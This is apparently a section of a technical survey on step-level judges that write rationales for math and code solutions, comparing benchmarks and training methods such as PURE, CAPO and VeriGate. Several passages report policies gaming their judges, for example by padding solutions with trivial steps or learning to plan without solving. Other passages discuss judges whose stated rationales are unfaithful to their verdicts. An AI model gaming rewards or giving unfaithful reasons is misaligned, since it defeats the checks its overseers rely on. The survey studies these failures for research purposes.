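The three best-controlled comparisons give little support to the idea, which researchers often suggest, that written reasons help most on hard problems, where a single pass through the network is least likely to be enough. The table shows how many F1 points the reasons added on each part of ProcessBench, from the easiest to the hardest. In the table, GenPRM uses one rationale per step, and R-PRM is the version trained only by imitation.

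| Comparison | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM 7B and direct judge | 14.8 | 14.5 | 17.7 | 13.9 |
| R-PRM 7B and classifier | 9.0 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| StepWiser 7B and direct judge | 13.9 | 17.8 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| StepWiser 1.5B and direct judge | 4.9 | 0.2 | 2.7 | −0.3 |

Writing reasons first makes GenPRM and R-PRM more accurate by about the same amount on easy and hard problems. StepWiser gains less on the hardest problems, and its small version gains nothing there. A likely explanation is that reasons help only if the judge can do the mathematics, and a weak judge given an olympiad problem writes a wrong argument before its verdict.

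Khalifa and colleagues did find a larger benefit on hard problems, but in a different test, in which ThinkPRM and the classifier selected among a policy's solutions. ThinkPRM's advantage appeared mainly on the top three of MATH's five difficulty levels and on the harder physics questions. On easy problems most of the policy's solutions are already right, so a better judge has little to improve.

The differences between judges also shrink when the judges are used to choose among solutions. Zhang and colleagues, who built the GPRM judge, list results for choosing among eight solutions on six mathematics benchmarks. R-PRM averaged 49.6%, majority voting 48.0% and the PRM800K classifier 47.7%. R-PRM's lead of 13.9 F1 points over the classifier became a lead of 1.9 points in accuracy. The accuracy lead was larger in a step-by-step search, where the judge picks each step from eight candidates.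 She and colleagues report 49.4% for R-PRM and 43.8% for the classifier in that setting.

### Outside mathematics

*PRO-Step* points out that research on step judges still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct. The widest comparison outside formal reasoning is *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), which tested four kinds of reward model across 14 domains. The models either wrote reasons or did not, and judged either each step or the whole solution. The judge that wrote reasons for each step was "not competitive". The judge that wrote reasons and gave one verdict on the whole solution was the most reliable, with significant gains in every domain. Among the judges that did not write reasons, scoring steps was no better than scoring whole solutions.

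Reasons worked well with a single verdict, so the poor result came from combining them with step verdicts. One possible cause is that merging many step verdicts into one score lets occasional false rejections add up over a long solution. The study measured how well each model separates good solutions from bad ones, so it doesn't directly contradict the finding that reasons help a judge locate an error. But it casts doubt on the idea that a judge that is better at finding errors in mathematics will also be better at selecting solutions in other subjects. ThinkPRM's seven physics questions and nine programming problems are weak evidence for that idea.

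*GUI-Shepherd* (2025) reports a more favourable result on tasks in which a model operates a phone or computer by looking at its screen. A step judge trained with written rationales improved the policy's choice of actions notably more than a version trained without them.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPRM, which was trained only on mathematics, on logs of agents that had failed at household simulations, web shopping and general assistant tasks. The 14B version found the earliest mistake in 54% of cases, compared with 45% for a debugging method built on GPT-4.1. They didn't test a version without reasons, so the result shows that the judge transfers to new tasks but not how much the reasons contributed.

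*TIM-PRM* (2025), which presents a judge for problems that combine text and images, also reports the drift towards approval that StepWiser showed without balanced labels. It calls this drift "lazy agreement" and counters it by reweighting the training examples.

### Newer judges on PRMBench

Most of the scores so far come from 2025 and from judges that are small by current standards. ProcessBench no longer separates strong judges well, since both o1-mini and the 4B judge trained with TIPS score above 85.

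PRMBench uses correct solutions from PRM800K into which a language model has inserted errors. The judge must label every step. The test covers nine aspects, grouped under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. The scores below come from tables by She, Zhao, Zhang and their colleagues.

| Judge | Writes reasons | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPRM, 14B (2026) | Yes | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| GenPRM, 7B, one rationale | Yes | 75.2 | 67.4 |
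| R-PRM, 7B | Yes | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | No | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| PRM800K classifier, 7B | No | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| o1-mini, prompted | Yes | 87.9 | 68.8 |

GPRM scores 12 points below o1-mini on ProcessBench but almost 6 points above it on PRMBench. Its training probably explains some of this difference, since GPRM learned first from solutions with inserted errors and then from PRM800K, and PRMBench consists of PRM800K solutions with inserted errors.

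Small differences on PRMBench are also suspect. She et al. report an overall score of 36.2 for the 7B Skywork classifier, while Zhang et al. report 65.1 for a model of the same name. This 28.9-point gap is larger than any other in the table above.

### Hard2Verify

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) is a harder test. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. Most of the problems are open-ended, usually asking for a proof, so a judge can't just compare the final answer with one it remembers. The mathematicians labelled strictly, counting a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake or used a result without justifying it.

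Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges on two tasks, labelling every step and finding the first error. They scored each task as ProcessBench does, with the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct cases and accuracy on flawed ones. A judge that is right half the time on each kind of case scores 50.

| Judge | Kind | Every step | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Reasoning model | 85.8 | 69.7 |
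| gpt-oss-120B | Reasoning model | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning model | 52.9 | 37.3 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | Scores only | 60.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Scores only | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted critic | 26.4 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted critic | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Prompted critic | 18.4 | 2.5 |

The 72B Qwen classifier scores 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 here, on the same kind of task. A 14B reasoning model matches it with a fifth of the parameters. Large models without reasoning training do worse than the classifier, so the ability to write a critique is not enough. Written reasons are not always necessary either, since UniversalPRM, a 7B model that returns only scores, labels individual steps about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 (60.4) and better than several reasoning models.

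The weak judges mostly failed by approving almost everything. One solution proved a general claim for only a single input, and a 36B reasoning model accepted the step without mentioning the gap. Telling a judge to be stricter doesn't reliably fix this. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) tested a prompt, optimised for ProcessBench, that tells the judge to be "as critical as possible". On Hard2Verify, the prompt didn't improve Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode.

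Accuracy also depends on how the judge organises its check. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a label on every step and derived the first error from those labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for finding the first error rose from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's rose from 69.7 to 75.7, but the 36B model's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. They suspect that labelling every step makes a judge look more closely, which helps only if it can tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

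These results are weak evidence about the latest models, which probably score higher. Small judges have also improved. The 4B judge trained on labels from Lean reached 72.8 on Hard2Verify in 2026.

### What the extra text contributes

A judge that writes a thousand tokens also does a thousand extra passes through its network, and the extra computation might help regardless of the text's content. Earlier work on ordinary question answering found that longer reasoning in a prompt's examples improved answers even when the reasoning was wrong. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026), a partial replication, found typical gains of 1 to 4 percentage points from wordier reasoning, many of them statistically indistinguishable from zero. If judging is similar, extra length could explain only a small part of a 12-point gain.

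Hard2Verify offers more direct evidence that the benefit of extra computation depends on how it is used. Raising gpt-oss-20B from low to high reasoning effort increased its score on individual steps from 59.7 to 70.9, but taking a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort checks brought no meaningful improvement. Voting did help GenPRM and, by about 2 points, StepWiser on ProcessBench, so the low-effort checks of Hard2Verify's harder solutions probably share the same mistakes.

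Prior training in long reasoning helps but isn't necessary. GenPRM and ThinkPRM started from models with such training. StepWiser and R-PRM started from ordinary instruction-tuned models, and their 7B versions still gained 12.6 and 8.7 points, respectively.

Another possibility is that the judge uses its rationale to solve the problem and then compares answers. If so, a judge that already has the correct answer should do much better. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) tested this by giving four newer models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the correct answers to PRMBench problems. The answers made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons and had a negligible effect in the twelfth. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the models may have been able to solve these fairly easy problems anyway.

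The content of the analysis does seem to matter. GPRM's analysis has four parts, and Zhang and colleagues retrained the 4B version without some of its parts or inputs, before any reinforcement learning:

| Version of GPRM | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Full | 72.3 |
| Without checking whether the step serves the problem | 64.7 |
| Without checking whether the step is valid in itself | 62.9 |
| Without its own earlier verdicts | 61.1 |
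| Without the later steps of the solution | 56.3 |
| Without earlier verdicts or later steps | 57.0 |

Removing a single check lowers the score by 8 to 9 points, although it also shortens the text. Hiding information lowers the score more. When GPRM is given neither its earlier verdicts nor the later steps, it still writes an analysis of every step but scores 57.0, about the same as the PRM800K classifier. Some of the apparent advantage of written reasons in newer judges may therefore come from the information the judge is given.

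*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) provides the most direct test of the reasons, though it concerns judges of whole responses rather than steps. Its researchers trained two judges with the same pipeline. The first received a reward for a correct verdict, and the second received that reward multiplied by a score for the quality of its rationale. The second judge gave more accurate verdicts, especially on code. When the researchers rewarded the rationale alone, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

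## Using located errors to correct and train the policy

If the only feedback a policy gets is that its solution to the shirt problem is wrong, it has to start again. If the feedback identifies step 3 as the error, the policy can keep the discount and the reduced price and redo the rest. If the feedback also includes the explanation that step 3 calculated tax on the original price, the policy has the information it needs to correct that step. Most published methods use only the step's position or a score and discard the explanation, so their gains come from locating the error.

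### Revising a solution from a critique

Zhao and colleagues tested GenPRM as a critic as well as a judge. A policy writes a solution, GenPRM checks it, and the policy receives the written analysis of every rejected step and tries again, for up to three rounds. They tested two policies, Gemma-3-12b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on four mathematics benchmarks. The table gives accuracy averaged over both policies and all four benchmarks.

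| Critic | Before revision | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 45.7% | 46.3% | 46.0% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 45.7% | 46.8% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| GenPRM, 7B | 45.7% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 51.5% |

GenPRM reports that its gain is 3.4 times that of the DeepSeek model. Averaging the individual scores gives gains of 5.8 points for GenPRM and 1.6 for the DeepSeek model, a ratio of about 3.6. The ratio is large partly because the DeepSeek model helped so little.

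The comparison is still informative because GenPRM is that DeepSeek model after training as a judge. The two probably have similar mathematical ability, so most of the difference seems to come from learning to check steps. The gains were uneven. Gemma's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 76.2% on the AMC 2023 competition, while Qwen's rose only from 34.5% to 34.9% on Minerva Math, a set of science problems.

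Three rounds of revision require up to three extra solutions and three checks. The results don't include a majority vote over four fresh solutions, which would have been a natural comparison because voting does well at small budgets.

### Discarding the rejected step

StepWiser's search gives the policy less information. The policy writes one chunk at a time, and the judge accepts or rejects each. Xiong and colleagues delete a rejected chunk and let the policy write another from the same point, with up to five attempts. The policy doesn't see the judge's analysis or the rejected chunk.

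The accuracies below are averages over MATH500 and 1,000 held-out problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition and school mathematics. The token counts come from MATH500 alone. Both judges were trained on labels assigned under the ratio rule.

| Policy | Judge | Accuracy | Tokens kept | Tokens discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 31.2% | 616 | 0 |
| 1.5B | Classifier | 35.2% | 596 | 476 |
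| 1.5B | StepWiser | 36.9% | 596 | 885 |
| 7B | None | 57.4% | 610 | 0 |
| 7B | Classifier | 61.3% | 641 | 220 |
| 7B | StepWiser | 63.3% | 653 | 295 |

A classifier provides about two thirds of the improvement. StepWiser adds another 1.7 points for the small policy and 2.0 for the larger one. Some of that extra gain must come from reinforcement learning, which wasn't used to train the classifier.

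The final solutions stay about as long as before, but the policy writes much more to produce them. With StepWiser, the 7B policy generates 56% more tokens than it does alone, and the 1.5B policy generates 2.4 times as many. These figures exclude the judge's text, which includes an analysis of every chunk it rejects.

Resampling works when the policy can already write the right step. If the policy taxes the list price a quarter of the time, a perfect judge will almost always find a correct step 3 among five attempts, since the chance of five errors in a row is 0.1%. If it makes the mistake 90% of the time, all five attempts fail 59% of the time. An explanation would be most useful in the second case.

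It is hard to tell how much the explanation adds in practice, but StepWiser and GenPRM can be roughly compared because both used a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On MATH problems, StepWiser's search raised accuracy by 5.7 points, from 73.3% to 79.0%, and three rounds of GenPRM's critiques raised it by 6.7 points, from 76.2% to 82.9%. GenPRM is also the more accurate judge on ProcessBench, so its slightly larger gain doesn't necessarily come from the written critiques. Deleting the bad step and trying again may achieve most of what a written critique does.

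### Choosing solutions to learn from

A judge can also improve the policy's training data. In rejection sampling, the policy writes several solutions to each problem and is then trained to imitate the ones a filter keeps. Checking final answers can't rank the solutions that pass, and some of those contain wrong steps. Xiong and colleagues therefore had StepWiser score every chunk of the solutions that reached the right answer, and kept the solution with the highest average score.

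| Selection among the 7B policy's solutions | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| No further training | 60.1% |
| Final answer only | 60.9% |
| Final answer, then classifier scores | 61.7% to 61.9% |
| Final answer, then StepWiser scores | 62.5% to 63.0% |

The ranges cover the three labelling rules. The 60.1% is higher than the 57.4% in the previous table because here the policy always chose its most likely next token instead of sampling.

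Scoring the steps roughly tripled the gain from the extra training, but the best StepWiser result beats the best classifier result by only six problems out of 500 on MATH500 and ten out of 1,000 on the held-out set. As in the search, the policy's training uses only the judge's verdicts, not its rationales.

### Assigning credit within a solution

Imitation treats every step of a selected solution as equally good. Reinforcement learning can treat steps differently, but that requires estimating how much each one contributed to the result, a problem called credit assignment.

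Suppose the policy writes four solutions of equal length to the shirt problem. Two reach the correct answer, 33. The other two calculate the reduced price correctly, but tax the list price in step 3 and end at 34. With an outcome reward, the four rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives the correct solutions an advantage of 1 and the flawed ones −1 throughout, including the correct steps before the error. If a judge locates the first error, the penalty can start at step 3.

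| Solutions | Signal | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct | Either method | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Two flawed | Outcome reward | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Two flawed | Penalty from the first error | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Penalizing steps 1 and 2 of the flawed solutions does less damage than it appears to from the table if all four solutions open with the same words. Those words get +1 twice and −1 twice, which cancels out.

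Problems arise when a flawed solution has a good opening that the correct ones lack. For example, the flawed solution might find the reduced price in a single calculation, as 75% of 40. Training would then make this shortcut less likely because of an unrelated mistake about tax. Other groups in which the shortcut leads to a right answer should eventually correct this, but the policy needs more samples to learn the same thing. If the penalty starts at step 3, the shortcut isn't penalized.

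The located penalty has side effects too. The shared opening now receives a total of +2 instead of 0, so training reinforces it even though it doesn't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. The penalty also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge misses the error in step 3 and marks the addition in step 4 as wrong, the real error gets 0 instead of a penalty.

### Summing step rewards or taking the minimum

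Many training methods score every step instead of locating the first error, so they have to combine the scores. Reinforcement learning usually sums the rewards from each step onward, which favours long solutions. Suppose a correct step scores 1 and a wrong step scores 0. If two solutions each have a single error, in the last step, the one with 3 steps totals 2 and the one with 10 steps totals 9.

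| Rule | 3 steps, one error | 10 steps, one error | 3 steps, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Summing the step scores gives a flawed ten-step solution three times the reward of a perfect three-step one. The policy can therefore raise its reward by adding trivial steps and leaving the error in place. RL Tango divides by the number of steps, which amounts to averaging, but easy steps can still offset an error's low score, and only taking the minimum score removes the incentive to pad.

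Normalising the step rewards within a group, as the process-reward version of GRPO does, doesn't solve the problem. If the group consists of the two flawed solutions, the first step gets an advantage of about +1.49 in the long solution and −1.49 in the short one.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that summing is the main reason PRMs fail in reinforcement learning. Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. If step $w$ has the lowest score $r_w$ in a solution of $n$ steps, the return for step $t$, meaning the total credit it receives, is

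$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The team implements this by changing only the rewards. Each score gets a weight that grows steeply as the score falls:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

At the setting they use, $T = 0.1$, a step that is clearly the worst gets nearly all the weight, so the usual code can sum the new rewards and get approximately the minimum.

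Their PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. For the flawed shirt solution, it might produce these values, before the algorithm subtracts a baseline:

| Step | Score | Return with a sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discount | 0.9 | 1.7 | −0.8 |
| 2. Reduced price | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 3. Tax on the list price | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| 4. Total | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Summing the scores lets the good score for the final addition almost cancel the penalty for step 3. Taking the minimum penalises step 3 in full, but it also penalises the two sound steps before it. Cheng and colleagues defend this by arguing that the earlier steps led the policy to write the bad one. This argument is weak for the shirt problem, where the same opening leads to the right answer half the time. PURE therefore removes the incentive to write more steps but still penalises sound ones.

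In their experiments, the difference was dramatic. Using the sum, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five benchmarks was around 30%, well below the 39.5% it had started with. The PRM had rewarded planning steps more than solution steps, so the policy learned to plan and never solve the problem. With the minimum, training stayed stable for 200 steps. The team reports the best saved version of each policy:

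| Rewards used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Final answers | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores, minimum | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Step scores, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Training on step scores alone worked about as well as training on final answers alone, and on MATH500 the policy reached the same accuracy in roughly 30% of the training steps. This is useful for tasks where nobody knows the answers, but it doesn't last because every policy trained on step scores alone eventually learned to exploit the judge.

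The best score, 53.3%, depends heavily on AMC 2023, a test with 40 problems. The policy trained on both kinds of reward solved 33 of them, while the one trained on final answers solved 24. Without AMC, their averages are 46.0% and 45.3%. The combined rewards did better for all three policies, so the gain is probably real, but it is smaller than it appears from the best score.

PURE's judge is a classifier trained on PRM800K, so none of this improvement needs a written rationale.

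### Penalising the steps a judge rejects

In *CAPO*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) use a judge that does write. They prompt a general language model with at least 70 billion parameters to review a whole solution and list its wrong steps. The prompt includes the correct final answer, so the judge mainly has to find where the solution went wrong. They also instruct the judge not to reject a step just because it uses a wrong number from an earlier step. In the shirt example, the judge should flag step 3 but not step 4.

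The judge writes four critiques of each solution, which are combined by vote. One rule flags a step only if all four critiques do, and the other requires at least two. Suppose each critique independently catches a real error 70% of the time and wrongly rejects a sound step 10% of the time. Requiring all four almost eliminates false alarms but catches only 24% of errors. Requiring two catches 92% of errors but wrongly flags 5% of sound steps.

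If $r$ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, each token $t$ then gets the reward

$$R_t = C\,r - P\,\mathbb{1}[\,t \text{ is in a flagged step}\,]$$

with $C = 2$ and $P = 1$. A token in a flagged step of a correct solution gets 1, which is still more than any token in a wrong solution. The algorithm normalises these rewards over all the tokens in the group. For the four shirt solutions, with steps of equal length, the advantages are:

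| Tokens | Outcome reward | CAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions, all steps | +1 | +0.96 |
| Flawed solutions, steps 1, 2 and 4 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Flawed solutions, step 3 | −1 | −1.61 |

The penalty on the error is more than twice that on the other steps, but the correct steps still receive most of the penalty they received before. Xie and colleagues say the method prevents unfair penalties on the correct parts of a solution, whereas at these settings it only reduces them. A larger $P$ would widen the gap between the penalties, but at $P = 5$ the policy learned to write long runs of simple, correct steps while its accuracy fell.

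The table shows average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. The Qwen policies, but not the Llama policies, went through the supervised fine-tuning in the second column before reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO on final answers | CAPO, half agree | CAPO, all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B | 12.5% | 13.4% | 13.9% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3, 3B | 18.4% | 21.6% | 23.7% | 22.0% |
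| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 29.9% | 28.8% | 30.1% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 31.3% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 33.7% |

CAPO beats GRPO in every row. When trained with a generative judge that gave only one verdict per solution, the 7B policy scored 31.1%, no better than GRPO. Locating the errors therefore seems to matter more than having a judge. The 7B policy scored 34.4% with a single critique per solution, so voting helped it very little.

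The GRPO baseline is weak, though. GRPO did not improve the 7B policy beyond supervised fine-tuning, while training on final answers added 5 to 9 points in PURE's experiments. One likely reason is that Xie and colleagues used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-8}$ for this policy, a fiftieth of what Cheng and colleagues used with final answers. About half of CAPO's 3.6-point gain comes from the AIME 2024 competition, where the difference is roughly two problems out of 30. On three tests outside mathematics, the 7B policy scored slightly lower with CAPO's majority vote (40.8%) than with GRPO (41.0%).

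Telling the judge the correct answer made little difference. In a separate comparison on the 7B policy, average mathematics accuracy was 33.1% with the answer in the judge's prompt and 32.4% without it. The method still requires problems with known answers, because the final-answer reward depends on them.

CAPO's judge writes critiques, but the training code extracts only the numbers of the faulty steps. The critiques can therefore improve training only by helping the judge identify those steps more accurately.

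*BoT-GRPO* (2026) penalizes individual lines of code for web applications. The penalties come from a compiler, a language model, and a program that checks code for common faults. Each penalty also applies to nearby text, shrinking linearly with distance. This should help when the reported line is close to the real fault but not exactly on it.

### Using the judge where final answers give no signal

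When every solution in a group gets the same outcome reward, GRPO gets no learning signal. Two methods use a judge mainly to provide one, the first when all the answers are right and the second when all are wrong. Both give the reliable check of the final result precedence over the judge, which limits what the policy can gain by fooling the judge.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, train a policy to write programs. The policy first reasons about the problem, then writes the code, and earns a reward for the reasoning only if the code passes every test. An earlier version of the work called this method Posterior-GRPO. Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, the total is

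$$R = R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{tests}} = 1]\; R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

where $R_{\text{tests}}$ is 0 or 1 and $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ lies between 0 and 1. A failing program earns nothing from persuasive reasoning. Among passing programs, the one with the best reasoning earns the most.

The reasoning score comes from a model that writes no text. Its training data came from a 32B model, which wrote a line of reasoning for each problem, then an improved version and a subtly flawed one. The scoring model was trained to score the better of each pair higher. On 219 new, hand-checked pairs, the 7B scoring model chose correctly 62.6% of the time, not far above chance.

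Even so, a 7B coding policy averaged 58.5% across its programming tests, compared with 54.9% for GRPO with test results alone and 50.4% before training. The largest gain over GRPO was on LiveCodeBench's easy problems, from 58.5% to 68.3%.

GRPO has the drawback of magnifying small differences in reward. If four passing programs earn 1.81, 1.80, 1.80 and 1.80, the first gets an advantage of about 1.73, the same as if it had passed and the other three had failed. With a judge this unreliable, some of those differences must be noise.

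*VeriGate* covers the opposite case. It uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses a classifier PRM only when all the answers are wrong. A 1.5B policy got every answer wrong on 45.6% of the MATH training problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass of GRPO.

In those groups, each step receives the sum of its own score and all later scores, which the algorithm then normalises across the group. The reported relative gains over GRPO, averaged over six benchmarks, are about 20% for a 1.5B policy and 12% for a 7B one, but the 7B average includes a 50% gain on AIME that amounts to one extra problem. Average accuracy rises from 24.8% to 27.8% for the 1.5B policy and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the 7B one.

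The team also tested partial versions of the method with the 1.5B policy, which allow a rough separation of its ingredients:

| Use of the PRM | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| One score per solution, in every group | 10.0% |
| One score per solution, only in all-wrong groups | 26.7% |
| Step scores with later steps added, in every group | 21.7% |
| Step scores alone, only in all-wrong groups | 25.3% |
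| Step scores with later steps added, only in all-wrong groups | 27.8% |

Restricting the PRM to all-wrong groups matters most. When the team used it in every group, the policy ended up worse than with GRPO, however they combined the PRM's scores. With the restriction, a single score for the whole solution gives two of the three points gained. Placing the scores on individual steps adds only 1.1 points, and it does worse than a single score if the later scores are left out.

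Summing also brings back the incentive that Cheng and colleagues warn about. In a group containing only the flawed 3-step and 10-step solutions, every step of the short one falls below the group average, while the first six steps of the long one are above it. VeriGate proves that raising or rescaling all the summed scores in a group equally changes nothing, but the proof doesn't cover differences in length. The restriction presumably limits the problem, because once the policy starts producing right answers, the PRM stops influencing it.

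### Learning from the words of a critique

Among these methods, only revision with GenPRM lets the policy read the judge's reasons. The others pass on a position or a score, and the judges in PURE, ReCode and VeriGate write nothing. There is therefore little evidence that the words themselves help. A direct test would give the same policy the same verdicts in three forms: only that the answer is wrong, which step is wrong, or which step is wrong and why. Zhao and colleagues compare different critics, but their revision results don't include a policy that is told only where the error is.

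Such a test would also have to account for critiques that reveal the answer. For example, the critique "Step 3 is wrong because 10% of 30 is 3" contains almost everything needed to finish the problem. When the critic is better at mathematics than the policy, part of any gain may come from the critic's own solution.

Written critiques could help train the policy on correct steps that it rarely produces by itself. Suppose the policy correctly taxes the reduced price in only 1% of its attempts. If it samples four solutions, all four will contain the error 96% of the time. A penalty on step 3 makes the mistake less likely, but it can't reinforce a correct step that the policy never wrote. A critique can prompt the policy to write that step. A developer can then remove the critique from the input and train the policy on the revised solution, so that it learns to get the step right without help.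 Xie and colleagues cite several methods that use a larger model to refine solutions during training, including Critique-GRPO, a 2025 method that combines written and numerical feedback.

Once the policy reads the critique, it matters whether the reasons are true. In the earlier example, the judge is right to reject step 3 but gives the wrong reason, that the discount should have been 15%, when the actual error is in the tax. CAPO would still penalise the right tokens because it uses only the step number. A policy revising its solution from the same critique might change the correct discount and leave the tax error uncorrected.

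## Whether the stated reasons are sound and actually used

A developer who reads rationales to decide whether to trust a judge needs the rationales to be true and the verdicts to depend on them. A judge can correctly reject step 3 of the shirt solution but give a false rationale, or a true one that its verdict doesn't depend on.

A judge that rejects the step because "the discount should be 20%" gives an unsound rationale, since the problem says 25%. Another judge correctly writes that tax applies to the reduced price. This rationale is sound but unfaithful, because the judge's training data included this problem with the answer 33, and the judge would have rejected the step that leads to 34 whatever it wrote.

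Besides reinforcing false reasons, training on verdicts alone permits unfaithful rationales, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the judge would have given the same verdict after writing something else.

The faults cause errors when the solution changes. If the policy corrects step 3 to "10% of 30, which is 3", a judge that acts on its complaint about the discount will reject a correct solution. The judge that relies on the known answer will approve "10% of 40, which is 3", because that solution also ends in 33. A policy that adopts the 20% discount and leaves the tax at 4 gets 36, which is further from the right answer.

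Models that judge whether code has a security vulnerability seem to often reach right verdicts with bad reasons. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) audited six stages of each written analysis separately and, at every stage, found errors about as often behind right verdicts as behind wrong ones. If the verdicts had followed from the reasoning, the wrong ones should have come with more errors. However, an audit that raised many false alarms could produce the same pattern.

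### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, which a team at Alibaba and two Chinese universities published in February 2026, measures how closely judges' reasons match people's. It studies preference judges, which choose the better of two answers, rather than judges that score steps.

The team started from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts chose between two answers and explained why. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, concrete points, and the team kept cases with three to seven points. The judge being tested lists five reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. Another model scores from 0 to 1 how well each of the judge's reasons matches each human point. A reason can count towards only one point, so a single broad complaint can't be credited for several.

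If $R_h$ is the list of human points, $s_{ij}$ is the match between human point $i$ and the judge's reason $j$, and $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing of the two lists, then rationale consistency over $N$ cases is

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|R_h^{(k)}|}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}^{(k)}$$

In one case, a user asks for adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human experts, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini all preferred the second of two answers. The experts noted that the first answer omits the product's name, uses hashtags and breaks the limit, and that the second leaves out the idea of playing in advance. o3's reasons included three of these four points, while o3-mini's included none. o3-mini favoured the second answer for its emojis and for a heading that describes the adverts as under 100 characters, but did not check their length.

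Over the whole test, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also had similar accuracy, but Flash's rationale consistency was much lower. The best of the 19 models reached only about 0.4.

The scores barely changed when the team used a different model to do the matching. But the scores measure whether the reasons agree with the experts' reasons, not whether they are true. A true reason that the experts didn't mention gets no credit, and the only penalty for a false one is that it takes up a place in the list. The team uses "deceptive alignment" for correct verdicts whose reasons don't match the experts'. That term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training while pursuing other aims, and these measurements don't show that.

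The team then used the human points to train judges with GRPO. The reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict correct}]\times\frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k}P@k\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{reason } k \text{ matches a human point}]$$

where $P@k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match. The part after the multiplication sign is called average precision. Suppose the experts made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. Average precision is then (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the second and third reasons match instead, it falls to 0.29. A wrong verdict reduces the whole reward to zero.

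This formula penalises a false reason only if a matching reason comes after it, so false reasons at the end of the list aren't penalised. The team didn't limit the length of the list during training.

The table compares judges trained with this reward to judges trained on verdicts alone. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small differences in quality despite differences in style, and JudgeBench tests judges on difficult knowledge and reasoning questions.

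| Base model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse, lowering rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21. Rewarding both verdicts and reasons raised it to 0.37. On creative writing, where the points came from different annotators, consistency fell from 0.24 to 0.17 with the verdict reward and rose only to 0.25 with the combined reward, so rewarding reasons there mainly prevented a decline.

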